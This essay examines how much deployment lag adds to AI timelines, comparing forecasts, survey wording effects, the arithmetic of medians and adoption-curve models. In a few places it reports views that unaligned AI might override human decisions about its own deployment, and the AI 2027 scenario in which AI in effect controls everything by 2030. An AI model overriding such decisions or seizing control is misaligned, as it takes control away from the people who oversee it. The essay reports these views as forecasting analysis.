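# How much deployment lag adds to AI timelines

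## What is being dated, and how a lag moves the date

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often name a year by which AI systems could do most of the work that people do for pay. The systems would actually do that work later, because firms have to buy them and reorganise around them, regulators have to allow them, and somebody has to build the data centres and power stations. Forecasters who agree on what AI will be able to do, and by when, still disagree about how long these steps will take. Some expect a few years, others one or two decades, and others several decades.

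The *capability date* is the year in which AI systems could do a stated share of work, whether or not anyone uses them for it. The *impact date* is the year in which AI has produced a stated effect in the world, such as a given rate of economic growth. The *deployment lag* is the time between a capability date and the matching impact date. Much of this lag is *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through firms, households and countries once it is usable. Forecasters usually summarise their predictions with a *median date*, the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Many forecasts are about *transformative AI*, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

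When typical capability dates were forty years away, an extra decade for adoption, or a decade less, hardly mattered. It matters a good deal if the capability date is close. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If the early end of this capability forecast is right, nearly all of the remaining wait for a changed economy is lag.

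Whether people disagree mainly about AI's capability or mainly about its consequences is an open question. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they were then doing, but only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of that link was very similar. The groups therefore disagree widely about capability but much less about its consequences. This finding bears only loosely on the lag, because two people can agree that capable AI raises unemployment and still differ by twenty years about when it will.

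### The milestones forecasters use

The clearest capability milestone is the ability to do remote jobs. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil (2023), who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject, estimated how long it would be until AI systems could replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, which correspond to 2027, 2036 and 2063. They did not have to estimate when employers would actually replace workers. A system that met the milestone would come close to a *drop-in remote worker*, forecasters' term for an AI system that can take over a remote job as a new hire would, without the employer redesigning the work.

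The matching impact milestone is the year in which AI has actually taken over 99% of those jobs. Forecasters rarely give both dates for the same set of jobs. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, comes close in *My AI Opinions*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His "diffusion gap" runs from AGI until AI does half of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten.

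Alexander's ten-year gap runs from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them. For the same course of events, the lag would be longer if he used either share at both ends. It would start earlier if he used half, because AI that could do half of the jobs will presumably exist some time before AI that could do 90%, and it would end later if he used 90%. His ten years are therefore not directly comparable with ten years from a forecaster who holds the share fixed.

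Milestones defined by economic growth are more demanding. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Cotra also worked, gives her definition of transformative AI. It is AI that drives *gross world product*, the total yearly output of the world economy, to grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and at 20–30% it doubles in two and a half to four. World growth above 5% a year is a much milder threshold, less than double the present rate, and it could come while people still did a large part of the work. AI might also take over every office job while output grew more slowly than 20% a year, because houses, roads and factories still took time to build.

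The 2023 dialogue also had an even later milestone, the year in which humanity or its descendants use 1,000 times as much energy as today. That is about ten doublings, which would take about 26 years if energy use grew in step with output at 30% a year, and about 38 years at 20%. So unless growth went far beyond the rates in Cotra's definition, this milestone would come about a generation after hers. Erdil was most sceptical here. He distrusted arguments that led to a thousandfold rise within 10 or 20 years, and a rise that large within 10 years would require energy use to double every year. The host remarked that both this milestone and the one about remote jobs were probably later than what most people meant by their "timelines".

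People who give AI timelines are dating different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists the time until a system with particular capabilities exists, until AI has some impact in the physical world, until AI has taken over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead. Several of these could happen before any growth statistic changed. Lifland and colleagues mostly forecast a milestone of this sort, the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human research team working without AI. They expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A deployment lag would add little to the date of such a milestone, because the company that builds the system would also be the one using it.

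### Definitions that leave the lag out

Cotra's definition of transformative AI leaves out most of the deployment lag, although it sounds like an impact milestone. Her 2020 draft report on AI timelines described transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. Slow purchasing, cautious managers, professional bodies that defend their members' jobs and ignorance of what the software can do make up a large part of any real deployment lag, but under this assumption none of them can delay transformative AI. The short version of the definition, which mentions growth of 20–30% but omits the assumption, seems to describe something that statisticians could observe.

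Some lag remains because of the word "profitable". A hospital that would have to rebuild its patient records before an AI system could help may find the system unprofitable this year, however capable it is. The time needed to build power stations and factories also remains, because the assumption covers use, not construction.

Cotra's date was for an even earlier step. She modelled the year in which a developer could afford the computation needed to train a system that met her definition, and her median was about 2050. Anyone who read that figure as a forecast of 30% growth in 2050 had allowed no time for adoption. Matthew Barnett and his critics argued over a similar omission in 2021, after he published an essay on long timelines.

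There is a reasonable case for her definition. Open Philanthropy wanted a timeline to help it divide its money between causes, including the risks from advanced AI, and some of those risks begin once a system exists. Including adoption would also have required her to forecast labour politics and licensing law. But readers who want a date for the economic effects have to add the years of deployment lag themselves. They have to do the same with much of the literature on AI and growth. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, for instance, examines the arguments for growth at ten times today's rates "once advanced AI systems are widely deployed".

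In later work on how fast AI capabilities might rise around human level, Davidson explicitly distinguished the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, that AI could readily automate from the share it actually automates. He called a rapid rise in the first a "capabilities takeoff" and in the second an "impact takeoff". His best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to readily do all of them. If the AI was aligned, meaning that it pursued what its developers intended, he expected its actual use to take about ten years to grow from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, though he said he was not confident of this. He expected the impact of unaligned AI to rise faster than its capability, because such systems might override human decisions about deployment.

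A deployment lag is the time between matching points on the two curves. Neither of Davidson's durations is such a lag, and the guesses are consistent with lags of different lengths. If AI use reached 20% of tasks in the same year that AI became able to do 20%, use would pass 95% ten years later, about seven years after full capability. If use reached 20% five years later than that, it would pass 95% about twelve years after full capability.

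To apply "readily", a forecaster also has to decide where capability stops and deployment starts. A model may have the skill for a job and still need software, tests and connections to a firm's records before it can do anything useful there. In *AI Timelines*, Cotra said that products built on language models had reached in 2023 the level she had naively pictured for 2021. A forecaster who dates the model would count those two years as lag, while one who dates the working product would count them as development, so the two could describe the same history correctly and report lags two years apart.

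### How wording alone moves a date

In surveys of AI researchers, the gap between the forecast dates for two milestones cannot be a deployment lag, though it looks like one. The surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled published AI researchers in several rounds since 2016. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is the point at which it would be *possible* to build machines that do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions are about feasibility, not whether anyone builds the machines, buys them or dismisses staff.

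*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reported how 2,778 researchers answered the two questions in the 2023 round. The chance reached 50% in 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, and in 2116, 69 years later, for every occupation becoming automatable. The 10% dates were 2027 and 2037, a gap of 10 years.

This order is illogical. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation. The date for occupations should be the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts put one question to some participants and the other question to others, so the contradiction is between the two groups' answers, and no single respondent had to hold both views.

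It has also lasted. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers put a 50% chance on full automation of labour only after 122 years. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives medians of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations in the newest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024.

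| Year of survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The survey team does not know why the gap is so large, but according to Portfolio, they think differences in definitions and in how the questions were asked may explain part of it. One guess is that "task" makes respondents think of something like a benchmark, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a primary-school teacher, with patients and parents who would object. If so, some respondents considered adoption when the question was about feasibility, and the later dates would include a deployment lag of unknown size. The published medians cannot confirm this.

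The newest figures predate nearly two years of AI progress, and the survey's response rate was 10%. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 answers and recommends summarising them with two points instead of a median. The pooled answers to both questions give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. These two points show the spread better than a median does, but pooling includes the disagreement between the questions in the uncertainty, so a reader can no longer see how much of the 55-year range comes from the wording.

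The date also depends on the share of work that AI must be able to automate. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could feasibly automate 21.5% of paid human tasks already, 40% within five years and 60% within ten. The median date was 25 years away for 90% of tasks and 50 years away for 99%. Two forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore publish capability dates of 2043 and 2068 if one used the 90% threshold and the other used 99%, and the second would wrongly appear more sceptical.

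The respondents' answer for 2018 was that AI could feasibly do a fifth of paid tasks that year. AI was certainly not doing them, and the world economy kept growing at its ordinary pace. Either there was already a sizeable lag, or the respondents interpreted "feasibly" loosely.

### Why medians do not add

Even when the lag matches the capability date, adding their medians generally doesn't give the median deployment date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI will become capable in 5, 15 or 40 years, all equally likely, and that the lag will then be 2, 10 or 40 years, also equally likely and independent of the capability date. The medians are 15 and 10, which add up to 25. But the nine equally likely totals are 7, 15, 17, 25, 42, 45, 50, 55 and 80, so the median total is 42 years.

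This happens because a single long delay is enough to make the total long. Capability has a two in three chance of avoiding the 40-year outcome, and so does the lag, but the chance that both avoid it is only four in nine. The other five times in nine, at least one of them takes 40 years and the total is 42 or more. Averages do add (20 years plus about 17 makes about 37), and so do medians when both distributions are symmetrical. Technology forecasts are rarely symmetrical. They have a long tail of late dates, which makes the median of the sum later than the sum of the medians.

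Such coarse distributions exaggerate the effect, because with only three possible values for each wait, the total jumps from 25 to 42 with nothing in between. A smoother alternative is an exponential distribution for each wait, in which an event that has not yet happened always has the same chance of happening in the next year. With the medians still at 15 and 10, the median of the sum is then 30 years, so adding the medians gives a date that is five years too early instead of seventeen. Fatter tails would generally make the median of the sum later.

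The median also depends on whether the capability date and the lag are independent. If slow AI progress always came with slow adoption, the 5-year capability date would pair with the 2-year lag, the 15-year date with the 10-year lag, and the 40-year date with the 40-year lag. The totals would then be 7, 25 and 80 years, and the median would be back at 25 years.

Alexander's median for AGI is 2034 and his median diffusion gap is ten years, which suggests 2044 for AI doing half of knowledge work, though he does not give that date. If he regards the two waits as independent, his median should probably be somewhat later, because his AGI dates extend further after the median than before it. How much later is hard to say, because he declines to give a 75% figure for the gap. He thinks other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

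### Lags that overlap with development

Simple addition can also give a date that is too late, because it assumes that nobody starts adopting AI until it is complete. Suppose that partial systems are usable from 2030, full capability comes in 2040, and adoption takes 15 years from first use. Impact then comes in 2045, five years after full capability. A forecaster who counted the 15 years from 2040 would predict 2055.

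With faster development, full capability might arrive in 2033, in line with Davidson's guess of about three years from partial to complete systems. If first use is still in 2030 and adoption still takes 15 years, impact still comes in 2045, but the lag grows from five years to twelve. A long lag can therefore result from fast AI progress as well as from slow firms. Forecasters who expect full capability early will tend to report a longer lag than those who expect it late, even when they expect the same impact date.

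The example assumes that early adoption counts towards the final result. If a firm spends the early 2030s fitting its work around systems that can do a third of a job, some of that effort (clean data, new contracts, staff who know how to check a machine's output) will help when a better system arrives, and some will be wasted. Davidson doubts that much of this reorganisation would happen in a short transition. Fitting a business around partial automation has typically taken decades, so three years would not be enough. In that case the lag effectively starts near full capability, and its length depends on how much adjustment a fully capable system still requires.

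### Growth milestones that never arrive

Slow deployment can do more than postpone a growth milestone. Suppose AI will eventually multiply world output by a factor *M*, and the gain follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest at the midpoint and slow again at the end. The standard form is the logistic curve, *s*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*kt*)), where *s* is the share of adoption complete at time *t* and *k* sets the speed. AI then adds ln(*M*) × *s*(*t*) to the logarithm of output.

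The curve is steepest at half adoption, where its slope is *k*/4. Let *T* be the time from 10% to 90% adoption. For a logistic curve *T* equals 2 ln(9)/*k*, or about 4.4/*k*. Putting the two together gives

peak growth in log output ≈ ln(*M*) × 1.1 / *T*.

Growth of 30% a year adds ln(1.3), or about 0.26, to log output each year. Solving for *M* gives the smallest eventual gain at which peak growth reaches a given rate.

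| Time from 10% to 90% adoption | *M* needed for 5% a year | *M* needed for 20% a year | *M* needed for 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.6 | 5 | 11 |
| 20 years | 2.4 | 28 | 120 |
| 30 years | 3.8 | 145 | 1,300 |

The required gain in output rises exponentially with *T*. If adoption takes ten years, an elevenfold gain is enough for a peak of 30%. If it takes 20 years, the gain has to be about 120-fold, and if it takes 30, about 1,300-fold. Alexander allows about 20 years for the personal computer to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being in use at most jobs. The 5% threshold is far less sensitive to *T*, and a gain of less than fourfold reaches it even if adoption takes 30 years.

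For a given *M*, slower adoption lowers peak growth. If AI makes output ten times larger, growth would peak at about 29% a year if adoption took 10 years, 13% if it took 20 and 9% if it took 30. Output ends up equally high in all three cases, but growth passes 20% a year only in the 10-year case. In the 30-year case, output could grow tenfold without meeting the growth definition of transformative AI in any year.

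These figures leave out the growth that would happen anyway. Including it, at about 3% a year, lowers the gains needed for a 30% peak to roughly 8-fold, 70-fold and 580-fold. Holding *M* fixed is a more serious simplification. Many who expect growth of 30% think that AI would speed up research, including research on AI, and that the extra output would pay for more computers and robots, so *M* would keep rising during adoption. Slow diffusion would then delay fast growth but not necessarily prevent it. A forecaster who rejects that feedback and expects a 30-year spread may well give growth of 30% a less than even chance of ever happening. That forecaster has no median date for the milestone, so adding years to someone else's date would misstate their view.

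## The view that the lag adds about five years or less

The lowest estimates come from people who think a capable AI system would need little help to spread. Several of them gave their reasons in 2021, in replies to an essay by Matthew Barnett. He had argued that transformative AI was hard to foresee within 50 years because of slow deployment, regulation and inflated hopes about how general AI was.

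### Replies to Barnett in 2021

One commenter agreed that all three effects should make forecasts later and that Cotra's report included little about them, but put their combined effect at "say, +5 years". One of the three, overrating the generality of AI, makes the capability date too early and doesn't involve adoption, so the lag itself accounts for less than the full five years. The commenter could also list many considerations that made forecasts earlier, and was unsure which set had the larger effect.

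The same commenter objected that Barnett's argument applied too broadly. Self-driving cars, 3D printing, reusable rockets, smartphones and virtual-reality headsets faced similar obstacles, yet nobody would predict that each would take 50 years. Someone could also have made the argument about AI 40 years earlier, and that forecast would have had only ten years left. Barnett answered that he was adding evidence other forecasters had neglected, not offering a complete case. The objection does show that a list of obstacles can't establish a particular number of years, but this applies equally to the commenter's own estimate of five years, which came without a calculation.

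In another reply, a commenter moved the dates in Cotra's forecast about five years later to account for deployment lag and regulation together, which shifts her median from about 2050 to roughly 2055. The commenter said the forecast already included some allowance for such effects, so the total allowance was more than five years. It is hard to say how much more, because Cotra's definition assumed that people would use the software wherever it was profitable.

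A third commenter thought that a true human-level AI would find work "in weeks not decades". Ordinary technologies spread slowly because people have to learn to use them and then decide to adopt them. An AI that did nearly every part of a human job better and more cheaply could step into existing roles as a highly skilled immigrant does, so nobody would need to learn much. It could also start companies, build factories and invest the profits without waiting for anyone to adopt it.

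A reader asked whether an AI slightly less able to step into human roles would arrive before this one. Someone else thought this would only weaken Barnett's case, presumably because adoption would begin before full capability. An earlier AI would also mean that "weeks" describes the end of adoption, after firms have spent some time with systems that almost fit the job.

### What would keep the total near five years

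Between them, the replies rely on the premises that competition forces firms and countries to adopt AI, that software can be copied instantly, that technologies spread faster than they used to, and that the remaining delays add a few years to the wait rather than multiplying it.

The commenter argued that competition would force the adoption of AI, because a firm that held back would go broke when rivals sold below its costs, and a country that held back would fall behind. A critic replied that regulators do not go broke when they hold an industry back, and gave nuclear power as an example. The commenter answered that nuclear power had never offered a large enough saving to force countries to adopt it, whereas AI would, and imagined China restricting AI while Australia used it to mine places too dangerous for people and to build self-replicating factories. In this scenario, Australian industry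 overtakes China's after five to ten years of exponential growth, which alone would make the lag at least five years and possibly ten. Competition can keep the total near five years only if governments react to the prospect of being overtaken, or if rivalry between firms in the same country drives most of the adoption.

Unlike a car or a fridge, which has to be manufactured, a new AI model can reach its customers over the internet in moments. But without a body it can do only the work that people do on computers, and one of Barnett's readers used telework to estimate how much that was. In 2020 Americans teleworked 5.8 days a month on average, up from 2.4. If AI took over all of that work in a single year, productivity would rise by 29%, which is 5.8 days out of about 20. That is within the range of growth in Cotra's definition of transformative AI, but it would happen only once. Spread over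 five years, the same gain adds about 5% a year. The reader also doubted that AI could take over all of this work, and expected much of what it could take over to be automated well before AGI.

So instant copying may be enough for a milestone about office work, but sustained growth of 20–30% also needs machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, an automated sector would take about five years to grow from 3% of today's economy to the size of all of it, and nearly seven years to grow from 1%. A lag of about five years or less therefore requires either a sizeable automated sector, including robots, at the start of the lag or a quick conversion of existing factories. Kokotajlo expects the quick conversion, and has described superintelligent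 systems converting car factories to make robots, much as governments redirected industry in wartime, and creating a robot economy within months.

If the personal computer is the benchmark, adoption has to speed up a lot for the lag to be five years or less. Alexander's figure for the computer was about 20 years, so AI would have to spread four times as fast to fit into five. He writes in *My AI Opinions* that early AI has so far spread faster than the computer in nearly every way, but his median assumes only twice the computer's speed. In a discussion about AI in 2040 that Epoch AI published, one speaker said that diffusion was going extraordinarily fast and that the roadblocks people expected had not appeared so far. Even so, the participants had put on record a growth figure of 10% a year by 2035. They joked that economists would call it insanely high and AI people insanely low.

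The delays also have to be few or overlap. Alexander estimates that regulation has held back Waymo, the driverless taxi company, by about five years, which is already the most this view allows. If a delay that long were followed by two years of fitting AI into firms and then three years of construction, the lag would be ten years. Alexander thinks it could be shorter mainly because AI can organise its own adoption. A firm that adopts computers needs an IT department, security experts and specialist software. AGI could do all that work itself, starting the day after the firm signed a contract, and could also plan staff training.

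### The tedious work of making products

The 2023 dialogue contains a more specific estimate of the delay from practical obstacles. Cotra said good language-model products arrived late because getting anything to work involves so many practical details, and Kokotajlo conceded the point. He had assumed that at least one AI company would enthusiastically pursue the fastest route to AGI, and he now attributed that assumption to the planning fallacy (people's habit of underestimating how long their projects will take) and to too much faith in efficient markets.

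Kokotajlo did not think the mistake changed his forecast much. In *AI Timelines* he said that product work "pushes things back by a few years", and contrasted this with an error about computation. Forecasts of this kind count the computation needed to train a system in powers of ten. If the available computation grows at a steady rate and AI needs twice as many further powers of ten as expected, the wait doubles. Kokotajlo thought product work would add its few years only once. He conceded that over the following five years the bottleneck might well be this work and the companies' conviction, rather than computation.

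Those few years fall largely before the capability date, which the participants were forecasting, so they are only indirect evidence about the deployment lag. But Kokotajlo's reasons for expecting a short delay also apply to the deployment lag. He thought AI could automate much of the slow work, and that a lot of the difficulty lay in making something useful to ordinary consumers. A company could use the same capability internally much sooner.

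When Cotra returned to the dialogue about a year later, her timelines had become substantially shorter, mainly because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected at tasks lasting a few hours. She had helped to fund a set of benchmarks expecting AI systems to take two to three years to master them, but one to one and a half years now looked more likely. The progress also seemed to be reaching real use with only a moderate lag, though she found this evidence noisier and more confusing. She did not say how many years she meant by "moderate".

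Nearly all the useful applications she could point to came from programmers and machine-learning engineers. Her friends regularly gave agents tasks that would have taken the friends themselves between a few minutes and an hour, and found the results valuable. For everyone else, she had again been too optimistic. She had expected an assistant that could book her flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping to arrive before agents could manage coding tasks of an hour or more. The coding agents came first, and she was still getting almost no use out of AI herself.

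The lack of widely useful AI assistants mattered less to Kokotajlo, who had never expected them until a year or two before superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. He guessed that by the end of 2025 AI would look as though it could automate AI research, but would still produce buggy and mostly unimportant papers. Perhaps two years later, he thought, it would do the job reliably. This is a lag of about two years between an impressive demonstration and reliable work, in the setting where he thought adoption was easiest. Sceptics had told Cotra that people would avoid AI because it was unreliable and risky. Kokotajlo agreed that it was unreliable, but expected the problem to end once AI was improving itself.

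### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors. Lifland retold it to the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview released in August 2026. In his account, AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. Robots begin building more robots in 2028, and by 2030, if the companies keep racing, AI in effect controls everything. That leaves about two years between superintelligence and an economy that AI runs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* similarly says that by 2030 AI has automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

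These dates come from a story that the team considered plausible, and the interval between them was chosen less carefully than it appears. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid self-improvement had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031. Lifland told Filan that the team changed little because rewriting the scenario around a later date, or a takeoff half as fast, would have been a lot of work. The two years also start from superintelligence, which is far more than the ability to do most jobs. In the group's later scenario, *AI 2040*, the US and China agree to hold superintelligence back until 2040, but only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

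Kokotajlo also told the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that coding would be among the first jobs to go and that most other jobs would be safe. Douthat added "for 18 months", and Kokotajlo agreed. He explained that once a company had fully automated programming, it would soon be able to automate many other kinds of work. He then turned to the acceleration of AI research, without allowing any time for employers to adapt.

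*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) is the group's fullest defence of fast adoption, written against the view that diffusion takes decades. It mainly argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, so the slowness of cautious institutions is weak evidence that diffusion will be slow. A hospital may spend months in meetings about software that predicts sepsis, but according to a study the essay cites, 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions.

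Critics of the fast view replied to such adoption figures that although 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. AI Futures Project answered that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. That answer is fair if the milestone is influence over decisions. It is weaker if the milestone is the share of work that AI does, because hours come close to measuring that share. The essay is mostly about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI Futures Project concedes that industry presents more barriers, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories.

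Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, allows for a longer lag. In the scenario he considers most likely in *My AI Opinions*, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, a gap of roughly six to eight years. He attributes much of the chance of a gap longer than three years to regulation.

Among the heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given the clearest figures for the lag. In February 2026 he thought that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses" in a data centre could be one to two years away. He said that trillions of dollars in revenue would not necessarily follow at once and could take another year or two. Fortune (2026) reported these remarks as his explanation for spending less on computing than he could, since even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. Anthropic gains from optimism about AI, but this risk gives Amodei a reason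 not to overstate how soon the revenue will arrive, so his caution about the timing is more informative than a casual guess.

Amodei's milestone of a trillion dollars in AI revenue is an early one. Workers worldwide earn more than $50 trillion a year in wages, so that revenue would equal at most 2% of what they earn. His lag of a year or two could be correct even if people were still doing most of the work at that point.

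Amodei made the remarks in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview in which Patel pressed him on why adoption should take any time at all. Amodei described two fast exponentials, one for what the models can do and another, slightly behind it, for their spread through the economy. He said large firms were adopting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but still many months after start-ups. The large firms had to get legal approval, check security and compliance, provide access for everyone and rewrite old software that stood in the way.

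He cited Anthropic's revenue as evidence for the speed of the second exponential. It had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. He expected growth to slow somewhat in 2026. From $10 billion, Anthropic alone would reach a trillion in two years if revenue kept growing tenfold, in a little over four if it tripled every year, and in nearly seven if it doubled. His two estimates together put trillions in revenue two to four years away, so his forecast allows for some slowing, but not for a fall to the growth rates of an ordinary successful company.

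Patel suspected that "diffusion" was an excuse for things the models could not yet do. He argued that employers go to great trouble to hire people, and that an AI system should be easier to take on because it can read a company's files in minutes, share what it learns with its other copies and spare the employer the risk of a bad hire. He thought that if firms still hesitate, the most likely reason is that the AI cannot do the job. Amodei disagreed, saying that diffusion was real and not only a result of the models' limitations. If Patel is right, the deployment lag is short, but some of what looks like slow adoption today is a lack of capability. Someone who accepts his argument could expect a lag of only a year or two and still expect the economic effects as late as a forecaster who expects a long lag, because they would expect capable AI to arrive later.

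## The view that the lag adds one to two decades

Few forecasters state a lag of ten to twenty years outright. Alexander's median of ten years between AGI and AI doing half of knowledge work comes closest, at the bottom of the range. The economist Tyler Cowen gives no number, but he expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which took about forty years, and more slowly than its builders expect. If Amodei's year or two is typical of the builders, Cowen's view is consistent with a lag of ten or twenty years, but also with one of five or thirty.

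Otherwise, readers have to infer the figure by subtracting one of a forecaster's dates from another. The best candidates for this are forecasts that Barnett and Erdil made while researchers at Epoch AI or shortly afterwards. Most of the gap between their dates has causes other than deployment lag, although the gap is wide enough to suggest a lag of a decade or more.

### Barnett's forecast of 2023

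In May 2023 Barnett forecast the first year in which gross world product would exceed its previous peak by 30%. A 30% jump in energy use would also count, as would a fall in the number of humans to below a billion. He thought this would probably happen within 15 years if there were no substantial delays or disasters such as a war. Once he allowed for regulation, other delays and the chance that his whole approach was wrong, his median was 20 to 30 years away. The difference of 5 to 15 years looks like a deployment lag of about a decade.

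However, both figures estimate when the same impact will occur. The 15 years already include the time firms would need to adopt AI if nobody stopped them, so the difference between the figures is the combined effect of regulation, disasters and Barnett's doubts about his own model. Those doubts are not a lag, and regulation adds to deployment lag only if it delays the use of AI rather than its development.

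Barnett also revised the forecast after readers criticised it. The later version puts the median at about 20 years, and its plotted curve has a median of 2045 and a most likely year of 2029. He said his underlying view had hardly changed. He had drawn the curve with the sliders on the forecasting site Metaculus, which could not express exactly what he believed, and he thought the new curve was a better compromise. The 2045 median reduces the difference from the 15-year date to about seven years.

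Barnett explained the 15 years in his replies to readers. He thought training transformative AI with 2023 methods would take about 10³² arithmetic operations, give or take a factor of a thousand. For a requirement close to this, Davidson's model gave a median date of about 2032 for world growth above 30%. Barnett then added about four years because general-purpose robots were not yet impressive, reaching about 2036.

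One reader thought the robots mattered less than that, because people could do the physical work under the direction of AI, and AI would need to automate only a small part of the economy, such as chip production. Barnett replied that four years was still reasonable, but that he might be too conservative.

Whether these four years count as lag depends on the capability date from which it is measured. If that date is when AI can do all work, including physical work, most of the four years come before the lag. Barnett's complaint about the robots of 2023 was that they could not yet do the work, and the time spent inventing robots that can is development. The four years are part of the lag if it starts when AI can do office work alone, because 30% growth still requires robots that can do physical work.

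Barnett estimated ordinary deployment separately. He expected the main training run for an AGI to take three to nine months, and fine-tuning and safety evaluation another six to twelve months. Deployment would then add one to three years even without regulation, while companies built or repurposed hardware and people adjusted their work. That estimate would put him among the forecasters who expect a lag of five years or less.

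He calculated that AI would need more hardware to match the human workforce. In 2023 the world had at most about $75 billion worth of AI chips, equivalent to 2.5 million of Nvidia's best chip at $30,000 each. Together they could perform at most about 10²² operations per second. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵, a perfect AGI program released that year could have done the work of about 10 million people, while the world labour force was about 3 billion. Even if each AI worker were ten or a hundred times as productive as a person, the total would still have fallen short. A new chip factory takes about three years to build, so he thought growth above 30% was very unlikely within four years, even if software that matched the human brain arrived at once. He thought superintelligence could plausibly bring such growth very soon, but he did not think it was close.

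Barnett's plotted median of 2045 is nine years later than 2036, his date with robots included. He expected regulation to cause substantial delay but did not say how many of those nine years he attributed to it. A critic replied that regulation might well cause no delay, and put the chance of no significant delays at 20% or more. Davidson's model, with aggressive settings, gave a 28% chance of transformative AI before 2030, and 20% of that is 5.6%, whereas Barnett's first version gave only 2%. Barnett agreed that he should probably have said 3–6%. If the critic is right, forecasters should treat regulation more as a chance of either no delay or a very long one than as a fixed number of years to add.

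Another reader objected that the first AGI might be very expensive, and much better than people at some things and worse at others, so it could need years or decades of improvement before growth reached 30%. Barnett conceded that he had not discussed this, but said the long tail of his forecast allowed for it. He doubted that cost would be the obstacle, because running a program that used as much computation as a brain would cost about as much as a human wage even on 2023 hardware.

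Slow adoption could also delay capability itself. With Davidson's default settings, which give later dates than the ones Barnett preferred, AI reaches full automation in about 2040. Without the boost from partial automation, the date is 2053. This 13-year difference depends on people using incomplete AI systems to speed up research and production. If firms were slow to adopt these systems, capability and impact would both come later, and the measured lag between them might not grow.

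### The dates from 2025

In the podcast episode *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, released on 28 March 2025, Erdil and Barnett compared their forecasts. Erdil's was the most cautious at Epoch, and Barnett's was one of the most aggressive. In April, Erdil gave another date for remote work.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | March 2025 | AI capable enough for 30% growth | 10–15, or less |
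| Barnett | March 2025 | Growth above 5% | 10–15 |
| Barnett | March 2025 | Growth above 30% | 20, or slightly more |
| Erdil | March 2025 | AI able to do any remote job | about 30 |
| Erdil | March 2025 | Growth above 5% | about 35 |
| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | about 20 |

Barnett's date for 30% growth is five to ten years after his date for capability because he was only 70–80% sure that growth would ever exceed 30%, even if AI were as good as people at everything and cheap to run. This doubt makes the median date for growth much later, even without any deployment lag. If growth has a 75% chance of following capability immediately and otherwise never comes, the chance that growth has arrived reaches 50% only when the chance that capability has arrived reaches two-thirds, because three-quarters of two-thirds is a half.

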